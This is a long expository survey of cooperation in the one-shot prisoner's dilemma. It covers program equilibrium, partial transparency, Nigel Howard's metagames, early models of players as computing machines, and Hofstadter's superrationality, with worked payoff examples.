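*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses a language model to interpret strategies that players write in ordinary English. In each round one player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. The model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. One of the nine strategies in the initial tournament is to share with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share in return. When two players use it, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with the rule, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, but the model chose sharing. This approach tolerates paraphrase, but the model sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy and has the dictator take the whole sum instead of sharing it with the player who submitted that strategy.

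### Partial information

Both kinds of condition usually assume that a program receives complete and accurate information about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption. In their model, a program receives a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A *transparency map* determines which belief it receives for each program the opponent could submit.

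If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, the model is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the model reduces to the base game. Most forms of inspection fall in between. For example, a player might test the opponent's program on certain inputs without seeing its code. The opponent could then submit a program that cooperates on all the test inputs and defects on others. If the real encounter isn't one of the tests, testing can't detect or deter the defection.

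Duclaux and colleagues measured the effect of partial information in a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets −1. Players choose from eight programs, none of which compares texts: always-cooperate, always-defect, four that run the opponent's program to see how it behaves, and two that search for proofs about it.

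The programs also need a rule for acting on uncertain information. Each one cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α, the *caution* level, to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. Transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, starting from eight equally likely programs.

They varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated the equilibria at each step. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common, starting from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs. With full transparency, every population ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

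With partial transparency, the result depended on how cautious the programs were and on what the information was about. In one version, programs are harder to tell apart if they behave alike, and in the other if their code is alike. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
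| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. The change was abrupt. With a caution level of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every population cooperated fully at 0.48. At a caution level of 1, programs cooperate only when they are certain. Without full transparency, every program in the set, including always-defect, retains some probability, so the conditional programs all defect.

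These numbers apply to one small set of programs. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs, and the table assumes one answer to it. Under the other answer, cooperation still prevails at high transparency but also appears in some separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also do not prove that more information always helps. More information can expose a deviation, but it also changes what all the other programs receive and may therefore change what they do.

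Cooperation also depends on how strongly programs respond to each other. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) study this by having each player submit a number instead of a text. If Row submits θ₁ and Column submits θ₂, Row cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and Column with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number.

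Suppose both numbers start at 0 and Row raises θ₁ slightly. Column's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much as Row's. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, Row's payoff is 1 − p + 2q, where p is Row's probability of cooperating and q is Column's, so this payoff changes in proportion to −1 + 2γ. Row therefore gains by moving towards cooperation if γ is above 1/2. This matches the general threshold Todorov and colleagues derive for games of this kind.

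That result concerns only the first small step. The players may move towards a point that isn't an equilibrium, and Todorov and colleagues give a separate test for that. The players also don't choose γ, so the model builds in the responsiveness that a programmer has to write into a clique program. When the researchers let a learning process adjust the responsiveness too, the process reached cooperation if responsiveness started above the threshold, but not reliably if it started at zero.

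### The code that runs

All these models also assume that the program a player submits for inspection is the one that runs. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that program equilibrium runs into difficulty if a player can modify the code after inspection. Suppose Column submits the clique program, and Row shows Column's program the same text but tries to run always-defect instead. Row gets 3 if the switch works and 1 if Column's program receives Row's real text. If the switch works with probability s, Row expects 1 + 2s, which is more than the 2 from cooperating when s is above 1/2. The payoff for exploiting a cooperator therefore matters here, although it is irrelevant to the original proof. If it were 300 instead of 3, cheating would be worthwhile for any s above 1/299.

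Schlegel and Sun describe *trusted execution environments*, isolated areas of a processor that protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Through *remote attestation*, such an area can give outsiders cryptographic proof that it is running a particular program. But researchers have extracted secrets from these areas by timing operations or tracking patterns of memory use. In a program game, such a leak could reveal a random draw meant to stay hidden.

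Even a proof that the right program is running doesn't ensure that its author will follow its output. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out the actions they output. The payoffs in his theorems depend on those actions, so something must ensure that they take place. In his example of the shared disk, a programmer whose program had opened some space to the public might close it again by hand. If both programmers can do this, both have a reason to, and the result is mutual defection.

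The economist Bruno Salcedo counts code-reading as a form of commitment, since it requires a delay between deciding on an action and performing it, during which the decision can't change. In *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2012), he asks how much cooperation is possible without commitment, repetition or payments between the players. In his main example, two prisoners hire a lawyer to attend their separate meetings with the prosecutor, which happen in random order. The lawyer advises each prisoner to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, and tells them nothing else.

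A prisoner who is advised to stay silent doesn't know whether the other has already had a meeting. With the payoffs used so far, each gets 2 if both follow the advice. A prisoner who confesses instead is equally likely to be first or second. If the prisoner is first, the other confesses too and both get 1. If the prisoner is second, confessing pays 3. The average is 2, the same as for staying silent, so the advice is just good enough to follow. If confessing against a silent partner paid any more, the arrangement would fail, but the clique program would still work.

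Salcedo shows that such arrangements can sustain many outcomes, but not everything that a folk theorem allows. The lawyer can arrange a punishment only for the prisoner who goes first, and they can't both go first. (Whether commitment to a program also settles the philosophical dispute over rational choice is a separate question.)

### Expectations and single deviations

Each player has to guess what the other will submit, and Nash equilibrium assumes that both guess correctly. Letting Column publish a program first would remove the guesswork but give Column an advantage. Column could publish the version of the folk-theorem program in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates with probability 0.51. Row would get 1.02 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so Row would submit it and Column would get 2.49.

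Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game because Nash equilibrium considers only deviations by one player at a time. If both players switched together from always-defect to the clique program, each would get 2 instead of 1. Two clique programs also withstand joint deviations, because no outcome of the prisoner's dilemma gives both players more than 2.

The definition of program equilibrium holds Column's program fixed when Row considers switching, however similar the two players are. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) contrasts this with its own equilibrium concept, in which players know one another's strategies in every possible world as well as in the actual one. In a program equilibrium, the programs can read the texts that the players actually submitted, but Column would not necessarily have submitted a different program if Row had.

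## Metagames: strategies that respond to strategies

If two players each promise to match the other's action, their promises don't determine what either will do. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, they can't both keep their promises. Kalai and colleagues give a retail example of such a conflict, in which two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. Shops more often promise only to match competitors' prices. In some models of competition between a few sellers, if all of them promise to match, each does best to charge what a monopolist would.

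According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nigel Howard was probably the first to study conditional strategies systematically, in a 1966 paper and then in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*. (He is not the J. V. Howard who wrote MIRROR.) He avoided contradictions by arranging the responses in levels. One player chooses an action and the other chooses a way of responding to actions. At the next level, the first player chooses a way of responding to those responses, and so on. Every response is to something on the level below, so no two responses depend on each other, and each combination of strategies has exactly one outcome. Howard called the enlarged games *metagames*.

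### Four policies

At the first level of the prisoner's dilemma, Row chooses an action and Column chooses a policy for responding to it. There are four policies: always cooperate, always defect, match Row's action, and mismatch it. With the payoffs used so far, the first-level metagame is:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
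| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome, even if the players randomise. If Column matched Row's move, Row would have a reason to cooperate, getting 2 instead of 1. But if Row cooperates, Column gets 3 by always defecting and only 2 by matching. Like Hume's second farmer, Column has no policy that does better than always defecting, whatever Row does.

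Giving both players a chance to respond at this level doesn't produce cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version in which each player chooses an action to take if they go first and a policy to follow if they go second. A referee picks the order at random. Each player has eight strategies, and in the only equilibrium both players defect whether they go first or second.

### Sixteen rules

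At the second level, Row chooses whether to cooperate or defect in response to each of Column's four policies, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Row's rule and Column's policy together determine both actions. For example, if Row's rule is to cooperate against "match" and Column's policy is to match, Row cooperates, so Column does too.

Only three of the 64 combinations are equilibria, shown here in bold:

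| Row's rule | Always cooperate | Always defect | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate only against "match"** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | 3, 0 |
| **Cooperate against "match" and "always cooperate"** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | 3, 0 |
| **Always defect** | 3, 0 | **1, 1** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

To check the first one, suppose that Row cooperates only against "match" and that Column matches. Row could switch to any of the other fifteen rules, but only the new rule's response to "match" matters. If it cooperates, Row still gets 2, and if it defects, Column defects too and Row gets 1. If Column switched to anything else, Row would defect. Column would then get 1 by always defecting and 0 by always cooperating or by mismatching, since both would have Column cooperate while Row defects, so neither player can gain by switching.

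At the first level, Row had a reason to cooperate with a player who matches, but Column had no reason to match. At the second level, Column has a reason to match, because Row defects if Column adopts any policy other than matching.

Row also has a good reason to choose this rule, because it is the best reply to each of Column's policies, with payoffs of 3, 1, 2 and 3. Marinoff, in *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, coins the term "set-theoretic dominance" for this property and says that the rule isn't weakly dominant. By the usual definition it is, since it never does worse than any other rule and does better than each of them against at least one policy. If Column expects Row to choose it, Column's best policy is to match.

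The game theorist Anatol Rapoport endorsed Howard's solution in *Scientific American* in 1967. He observed that in the second-level metagame, what is best for each player separately no longer conflicts with what is best for both together. But Marinoff notes that Rapoport also thought somebody still had to translate the solution into a social setting.

### Higher levels

The hierarchy can continue to a third level, where Column responds to Row's sixteen rules and has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to do so. Mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium outcome at every higher level, but the tables soon become unmanageable. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this complexity may be why Howard's model found few applications.

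Howard also proved a theorem that makes the tables unnecessary, because it can be applied directly to the outcomes of the base game (summarised in Ille, 2013, *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*). An outcome is *metarational* for a player if, whatever the player switches to, the others have some reply that leaves the player no better off than before. An outcome is stable if it is metarational for everyone.

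Mutual cooperation passes this test. If Row switches to defecting, Column can also defect, and Row gets 1 instead of 2. Mutual defection passes because neither player can gain by switching. The other two outcomes fail because the player who cooperates gets 0 and could guarantee at least 1 by defecting.

With two players, the test amounts to requiring that each get at least the maximin value for pure actions, the same minimum as in Fortnow's model. Howard's theory therefore has something like its own folk theorem, which uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes, without lotteries or exact payoffs.

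### Which metagame are they playing?

People in a prisoner's dilemma choose between two actions, not among policies and rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks how they would decide which level to play at and which of them would match the other.

The answer to the second question doesn't change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players get 2 either way, but it determines who wins in matching pennies, where Row wins if the sides match and Column wins if they differ. If the hierarchy starts with Column responding to Row's action, Column can always show the other side, and no rule that Row adopts at the second level can prevent this. If it starts with Row responding to Column's action, Row always wins. Both hierarchies are metagames of matching pennies, and nothing in the game itself gives a reason to choose one over the other.

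Even players who agree on a metagame need a way to learn each other's strategies. Row's rule is to cooperate only against "match", but Row never sees Column's policy. Defenders of the theory can reply that a strategy is only a plan. A chess player can decide how to answer each opening move without knowing which one the opponent will choose, and Row can likewise decide how to answer each policy.

This explains how Row can form such a plan but not how to carry it out. The chess player sees the opponent's move before answering it, but in a single simultaneous game Row has to act without seeing anything. Row can then follow a plan that depends on Column's policy only if Row can predict that policy.

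In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) tries to supply what is missing by assuming that the players can predict each other, with one as leader and the other as follower. The assumption comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already forecast someone's choice.

The predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose Column, the follower, forecasts Row's action correctly with probability r and copies the forecast. Row then expects 2r from cooperating and r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r from defecting, so cooperating is better if r is above 3/4. Column also needs a reason to copy. Suppose Column's forecasts are perfect and Row correctly predicts with probability s whether Column intends to copy or to defect regardless. If Row cooperates only when expecting Column to copy, Column gets 1 + s on average by copying and 3 − 2s by defecting regardless, so copying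 is better if s is above 2/3.

So the metagame solution can work between people who know each other well. But the assumption replaces the original problem with an easier one, because in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma neither player's choice affects what the other expects.

Ille raises a similar difficulty about *conflict analysis*, a method that Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel developed from Howard's work and published in 1984. The method counts a reply as a deterrent only if it benefits the player who makes it. If Row defects, Column can raise its own payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too, so this reply counts and mutual cooperation is stable here as well. But the players can rely on this only if each believes that the other will correctly anticipate their choice, that the other believes the same of them, and so on. Ille calls this a very restrictive assumption. He also notes that if the players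 start from one of the four outcomes at random, they end in mutual defection three times out of four, because they end in mutual cooperation only if they start there.

### Does the dilemma come back?

Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that metagames don't solve the problem. If Row convinces Column to cooperate, by explaining metagames or otherwise, Row can now do better by defecting. The same is true for Column, so the players are back in a game with the same structure as the original, and both defect.

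Marinoff makes much the same objection after working through the metagame in detail. If the argument convinces one prisoner to cooperate, it may convince the other that there is somebody to exploit. He proposes an experiment in which three hundred pairs of strangers, in three equal groups, would each play the prisoner's dilemma twice. All would hear a lecture on the dilemma, but one group would also learn about the metagame before the first round, another only before the second, and the third not at all. Marinoff sees no reason to assume that those who knew about the metagame would cooperate more.

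The objection is right about the base game but doesn't reveal a mistake in the metagame, where Row can't defect and keep Column's cooperation because Column's policy is to match. Robinson's argument works because Column's policy isn't binding, so Column has already settled on cooperating by the time Row defects. The dilemma therefore returns unless something binds the players to their policies and rules, and nothing in Howard's hierarchy does.

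Howard answered in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976) that his solution is "descriptive, not normative". He shows that cooperation is an equilibrium of a certain metagame, not that a rational player ought to cooperate.

This answers Robinson, who was looking for a way out of a paradox about rationality. The theory is less satisfying as an account of how people behave. People often cooperate in experiments, which the theory allows, but it also allows mutual defection and doesn't predict when each will occur.

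### Responding to actions without a hierarchy

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) lets both players respond to each other's actions at once and adds a rule to handle the contradictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses one of the four policies from Howard's first level. If exactly one pair of actions fits both policies, that pair is the outcome. If several fit, the outcome is the one that both players like best. If none fits, or the players disagree about which is best, both get the worst payoff in the game.

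Two players who match now cooperate, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their policies and both players prefer mutual cooperation. If Row switches to always defecting, only mutual defection fits and Row gets 1. If Row switches to mismatching, no outcome fits and Row gets 0. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to match, and there is no need to decide who responds to whom.

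For two players, Bastianello and Ismail prove a folk theorem with the same floor as Howard's test, the maximin value for pure actions. With four or more players, every combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome, however bad. The players can choose their responses so that if anyone deviates, no outcome fits all the responses and the added rule gives everyone the worst payoff. Because the punishment comes entirely from that rule, there is good reason to be suspicious of it. Bastianello and Ismail therefore also study equilibria that no group of players can profitably leave together.

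Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, propose implementing such responses with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can change once they are published. Each player would publish a response and deposit enough money to carry it out. A central contract would then look for an outcome that fits all the responses and make the payments.

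In games where players decide how much to invest, allowing only responses that never fall when the others invest more prevents contradictions. If there are finitely many possible investments, at least one outcome always fits every player's response. For example, in a game where each investment benefits everyone but leaves the investor with a net loss, each player could match the average of the others, rounded down. If all do so, they can all invest the maximum. If one player instead refuses to invest anything, the only outcome that fits is that nobody invests.

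The undercutting shops' promises are also of this kind, since each shop charges more when the other does. But no pair of prices satisfies both promises, because there is always a lower price. If prices couldn't go below zero, the only pair that satisfied both would be for each shop to charge nothing.

### Responding to texts

Kalai and colleagues instead have the advertisements respond to each other. Suppose both shops post a price of $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's *posted* price. Both then charge $450, so customers know what they will pay, although neither shop has undercut the other's final price.

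Programs in Tennenholtz's model likewise respond to finished texts, so both players can respond at once without being assigned to levels. The computer also runs whatever the players submitted, which deals with Robinson's objection as long as the players can't override the result.

Howard's cooperative equilibrium can be written as a pair of programs. Column submits the copying program, which runs Row's program and takes the same action. J. V. Howard called a similar program a first-level metagame strategy. Row submits a program that cooperates if the text of Column's program exactly matches the copying program and defects otherwise. Row's program doesn't run Column's, so both programs finish, and both cooperate. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1. If Row submits another program that finishes, Column's program copies its action and Row gets at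 most 2.

In a metagame, "match" is a single policy however it is worded, but when the strategies are written as programs, Row's program cooperates with only one version of the copying program. The players also still have to agree on their roles. If both submit Row's program, both defect, and if both submit the copying program, neither program ever finishes. Players who both use the clique program have to agree on its text, but not on who will do the matching.

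## Players modelled as computing machines before 2004

The players in Nigel Howard's theory needed to know each other's strategies, but the theory gave them no way to find out. In the 1980s a few economists assumed this knowledge by modelling each player as a computing machine that receives a description of the other machine before choosing an action. They wanted both to explain cooperation and to work out what "rational" means when players have to reason about each other.

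### From rationality to algorithms

Game theorists usually assume that both players are rational, that each knows this about the other, that each knows that the other knows it, and so on. J. V. Howard objected that this assumption isn't clear until someone defines "rational". He saw game theory as an attempt to find the definition, and thought it had succeeded only for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Ken Binmore (1987) made a similar complaint in *Modeling Rational Players*, saying that he could easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with serious arguments for it.

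Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the difficulty with a game known as the battle of the sexes:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players want to match, but Row would rather match on a and Column on b. If Column always tries for its own highest payoff, Row should play b. But perhaps Column does this only against opponents who seem weak, in which case Row also needs to know what Column thinks of Row. Row might be able to work out what to play by knowing how Column decides, but not by knowing only that Column is rational.

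Binmore proposed modelling the players as Turing machines and starting the game with an exchange of their Gödel codes, which are whole numbers that encode the machines. Howard and Rubinstein both credit him with the image of players wearing these numbers on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues quote his argument that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit their mistakes. Otherwise the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too.

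There is also a mathematical reason to model players as machines. Suppose we define a type of player as any rule that assigns one of two actions to every type of opponent. If there were three types, there would be 2³ = 8 such rules, and therefore eight types. Eight types would give 256 rules. (The same growth produced the 4, 16 and 65,536 strategies of Nigel Howard's metagames.) Even an infinite set of types is smaller than the set of rules for responding to it, so players can't read each other completely in a model that includes every conceivable rule. As Rubinstein explains, we can avoid this problem by defining a type as an algorithm. Every algorithm has a finite text, which another algorithm can take as its input, and most conceivable rules have no algorithm.

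### Reading moves and reading code

Axelrod's tournaments used programs as players, but the programs couldn't read each other's code. Hofstadter (1983) describes the first tournament in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Axelrod received fourteen entries and added a program that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and could use the record of the moves so far. The winner, Anatol Rapoport's TIT FOR TAT, cooperated in the first round and then repeated the other program's previous move. In a game with only one round, TIT FOR TAT would be the same as a program that always cooperates.

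In Howard's imaginary tournament, the players wear masks, so nobody can recognise an individual opponent, but each can read the other's program. A program may keep notes on the types it has met. But Howard counts stored data as part of a program's text if the program uses it, so a program that uses its notes becomes a different type.

Other economists used machines to represent players with limited memory in repeated games. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that such limits can make almost complete cooperation an equilibrium even when the number of rounds is fixed, if there are enough rounds. As Rubinstein explains, the machines begin by sending each other random messages, coded as sequences of moves, and each must repeat back the message it receives. If either fails, both defect from then on. Preparing for all the possible messages uses up the memory a machine would need to count the rounds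 and defect at the end. Rubinstein finds it artificial to use moves as a code, and doubts that this explains why people cooperate in such games. These machines respond only to moves, so the method can't produce cooperation in a game with a single round.

### Two programs that simulate each other

A program that can read its opponent's code might try to work out what the opponent will do by running that code, with its own program as the input, and then choose the best reply. Howard calls this an apparently easy way to do well in his tournament, but if both programs do it, neither ever finishes, because they enter an infinite regress like that of two copying programs.

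Cubitt and Sugden (2014) write in *Common reasoning in games* that Binmore took this regress to show that perfect rationality is "an unattainable ideal". They also mention a related argument by Bacharach, who questioned in 1987 whether players can always justify equilibrium play by their own reasoning, even in a game with only one equilibrium.

The regress is an obstacle to predicting an opponent but not to reading one. The self-recognising programs of McAfee and Howard avoid it because they compare texts without running anything. (Later programs avoid it by searching for proofs about the opponent or by simulating in ways that are sure to end.)

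McAfee's and Howard's result was narrower than Tennenholtz's because it covered only two players and the prisoner's dilemma. Howard tested for evolutionary stability instead of defining an equilibrium between programs.

### Fast programs and slow programs

Howard requires every program to answer within a fixed time so that his tournament is well defined. He then supposes that some programs run on faster computers than others, and that a fast program always has time to work out what a slow one will do. The fast program can then forecast the slow program's action and take the same action, a strategy Howard calls TAT-FOR-TAT.

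The slow program now faces Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about a reliable predictor. Defecting would get it 1 more than cooperating, whatever the fast program has forecast. But the forecast is always right, so the slow program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Howard concludes that it should cooperate, despite the dominance argument for defecting.

A slow program can't predict what the fast program will do, but it can recognise the fast program. Howard supposes that everybody writing for a slow computer has a listing of the fast program and stores a copy of it in their own program. These slow programs cooperate with the fast program and with exact copies of themselves, and defect against everything else. Slow programs by different authors therefore defect against each other, while the fast program gets cooperation from every program, as long as it also recognises its own copies.

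For example, suppose four copies of the fast program enter a tournament with three types of slow program, two copies of each. Everyone plays everyone else once, with the payoffs used so far. A fast program gets 2 from each of its nine games, for a total of 18. A slow program gets 2 from each of its four games against fast programs and 2 from the game against its copy, but only 1 from each of the other four, for a total of 14.

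If the fast program were rewritten to defect whenever it forecasts cooperation, to try to get a payoff of 3, its text would change and the slow programs would no longer recognise it.

Computers that were faster still could forecast the fast programs. Howard also considers replacing the time limit with a rule that every program must stop eventually. A program could then run its opponent for N steps, copying the opponent's action if it finishes in that time and defecting if it doesn't. For any program, another program with a large enough N can forecast its action. There is no largest N, so no program can forecast all the others.

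Two programs of this kind can't achieve cooperation by forecasting alone. Suppose that one has a limit of a thousand steps and the other a limit of a million. The second can't answer until it has run the first to the end, so the first gets no answer within its limit and defects. The second then defects too, either by copying the first or, if it runs out of steps, by default. Two copies with the same limit also run out of steps and defect. To cooperate with their copies, such programs need another method, such as comparing their texts.

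### Is any machine always rational?

A more general question is whether a machine could give a best reply to every opponent it might meet. Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990) extended Binmore's analysis. Church's thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure we would intuitively call a calculation, so a limit on Turing machines would apply to every player who decides by calculating. Barasz and colleagues describe Anderlini's results and those in Canning's *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) as showing that optimality is impossible for machines that read each other's code.

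Rubinstein, who draws on Binmore and Anderlini, gives short versions of the arguments. In the battle of the sexes, Row could submit a machine that runs Column's machine and takes the same action. Matching is always the best reply in this game, so Row's machine gives a best reply whenever Column's produces an action. If Column's machine runs forever, so does Row's, and the players take their default actions. If both defaults are b, the players still match, and Row's machine has still given a best reply. Two of these machines would simulate each other forever, but the players would still match because both would play b by default. The same method works in any two-player game in which the default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

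If Row's default is a and Column's is b, then for any machine Row chooses, Column can submit a "spoiler" that runs Row's machine on the spoiler's own text and takes the other action. If Row's machine never stops, neither does the spoiler, and the two default actions don't match either. Row's machine therefore fails to give a best reply to the spoiler, so no machine can give a best reply to every opponent.

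Rubinstein also has an example in which both players' default is b but no machine works for Row:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Row's best reply is a if Column plays a, and c if Column plays b. Action b is never a best reply for Row, so a successful machine must always stop and choose a or c. A spoiler can run that machine and then play b if it chooses a, and a if it chooses c, so Row's choice is wrong in both cases.

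This result is less damaging to rationality than it sounds. It rules out a machine that gives a best reply to every opponent, including opponents that hurt themselves, which is a very demanding standard. The spoiler hurts itself because Column gets more from a than from b whatever Row does. When it plays b against a, it gets 2 instead of 3. If Row is sure that Column won't choose a dominated action, Row can play a.

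Canning considers two agents who each use an algorithm to decide what to do, where the algorithms are common knowledge. Canning proves that the agents can act rationally if we consider only a natural subset of solvable games and opponents who use rational algorithms, and that the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs a different algorithm. Canning's general theory is about how to choose an action against a known algorithm, whereas Tennenholtz's theorem is about which programs the players would submit.

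### Rational actions and rational machines

If we judge a machine by whether its action is a best reply to the opponent's action, the prisoner's dilemma is trivial, because only programs that always defect meet this standard against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore rejected cooperation in this game as irrational. He had proposed that players read each other's codes, as they do in a program game, but he didn't think this alone made cooperation rational.

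Rubinstein took the further step of applying rationality to the choice of machine. He compares three reasons for cooperating:

- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" doesn't determine an action when both players follow it.
- "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires each player to know the other's intentions, which depend on the player's own action.
- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" is something a machine can check, and Rubinstein sees nothing illogical in it.

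Rubinstein then defines a *machine game*, in which each of two players chooses a machine that reads the other machine's description and selects an action. Two copies of the self-recognising machine form a Nash equilibrium of this game, and both cooperate. Rubinstein made this observation six years before Tennenholtz, whom Barasz and colleagues credit with it.

Rubinstein also states a small folk theorem and leaves the proof as an exercise. He calls an outcome *enforceable* if each player has a punishing action that holds the other to no more than the other's payoff in that outcome. The theorem is that every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the machine game. One can prove it by constructing two machines that recognise each other, like Howard's P and Q. Each plays its part in the outcome if it meets the other, and its punishing action if it meets anything else.

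Tennenholtz's theorem covers much more than Rubinstein's, because it allows random agreements and punishments and any number of players. In Rubinstein's theorem, agreements and punishments consist of single definite actions, so the only enforceable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This excludes the agreement that gives Row 1.5 and Column 2.25. In matching pennies, his theorem makes no outcome enforceable, because punishment there requires randomising.

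His discussion of earlier work doesn't mention self-recognising programs or the machine game.

Unlike these folk theorems, Anderlini's *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (1995) predicts which equilibrium the players will reach, for two-player games in which one outcome is best for both. The players can communicate freely once before the game, and may use only strategies that a machine can compute. In equilibrium, their strategies must also withstand small disturbances, which must themselves be computable. Only the payoffs of the best outcome survive this test, so in the stag hunt both hunters would go after the stag. The prisoner's dilemma isn't a game of this kind, because each player's favourite outcome is to defect while the other cooperates.

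## Superrationality: cooperating because the other player reasons alike

Rubinstein's self-recognising machine reads its opponent's description to check whether the two are alike. An older argument for cooperation assumes that the players are alike instead of having them check. J. V. Howard traces it to Anatol Rapoport in 1966, followed by a discussion by the philosopher Lawrence Davis in 1977 and a restatement by Hofstadter in 1983. Rapoport didn't press the argument and soon preferred Nigel Howard's metagames, but Davis defended it in his 1977 discussion and again in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis held that rational players should cooperate under certain conditions.

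### From likeness to cooperation

The argument goes like this:

1. Both players are fully rational, and each knows this about the other.
2. They face the same problem, because swapping the players leaves the prisoner's dilemma unchanged.
3. A problem of reasoning has one correct answer, which every fully rational person will find.
4. So both players will make the same choice.
5. So only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur.
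6. Each player prefers mutual cooperation, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter compares the players to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39, without either influencing the other. He calls players *superrational* if they reason in this way and count on one another to do so. Each must not only be rational but also rely on the others' rationality, rely on the others to do the same, and so on.

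Superrational players may randomise, but they all use the same probabilities. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, two players who each cooperate with probability p have an expected payoff of 1 + p each, so they should cooperate with certainty. In other games, they do better by randomising. Hofstadter imagines twenty people who can each apply for a billion-dollar prize, but someone wins it only if exactly one person applies. Without randomising, either all of them apply or none does, so nobody wins. If each applies with probability 1/20, somebody wins about 38% of the time.

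A player who loses the roll then has no chance of winning without applying, and so might as well apply anyway. Hofstadter replies that anyone who would ignore the die never really decided to follow it. He adds that ordinary people might want a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result, which would be a commitment device.

### Twenty friends and a telephone

Hofstadter tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty of his friends, with money from *Scientific American*. Each friend was to phone him on the day the invitation arrived, without consulting anyone, and answer C (cooperate) or D (defect). That answer was the friend's move against each of the other nineteen. Mutual cooperation paid $3 each and mutual defection $1 each. If the two moves differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Hofstadter asked his friends to make as much money as they could, not to beat the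 others, and told them they were all about equally bright. They would get $57 each if everyone cooperated and $19 each if everyone defected.

Fourteen defected and got $43 each. The six who cooperated got $15 each.

Most of the defectors he quotes gave some version of the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner compared the game to Newcomb's problem and defected with regret. Axelrod, who had run the tournaments of repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

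The cooperators hadn't followed the superrational argument either. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, meaning he would rather be cheated than cheat. Hofstadter complained that such people had cooperated "for the wrong reasons".

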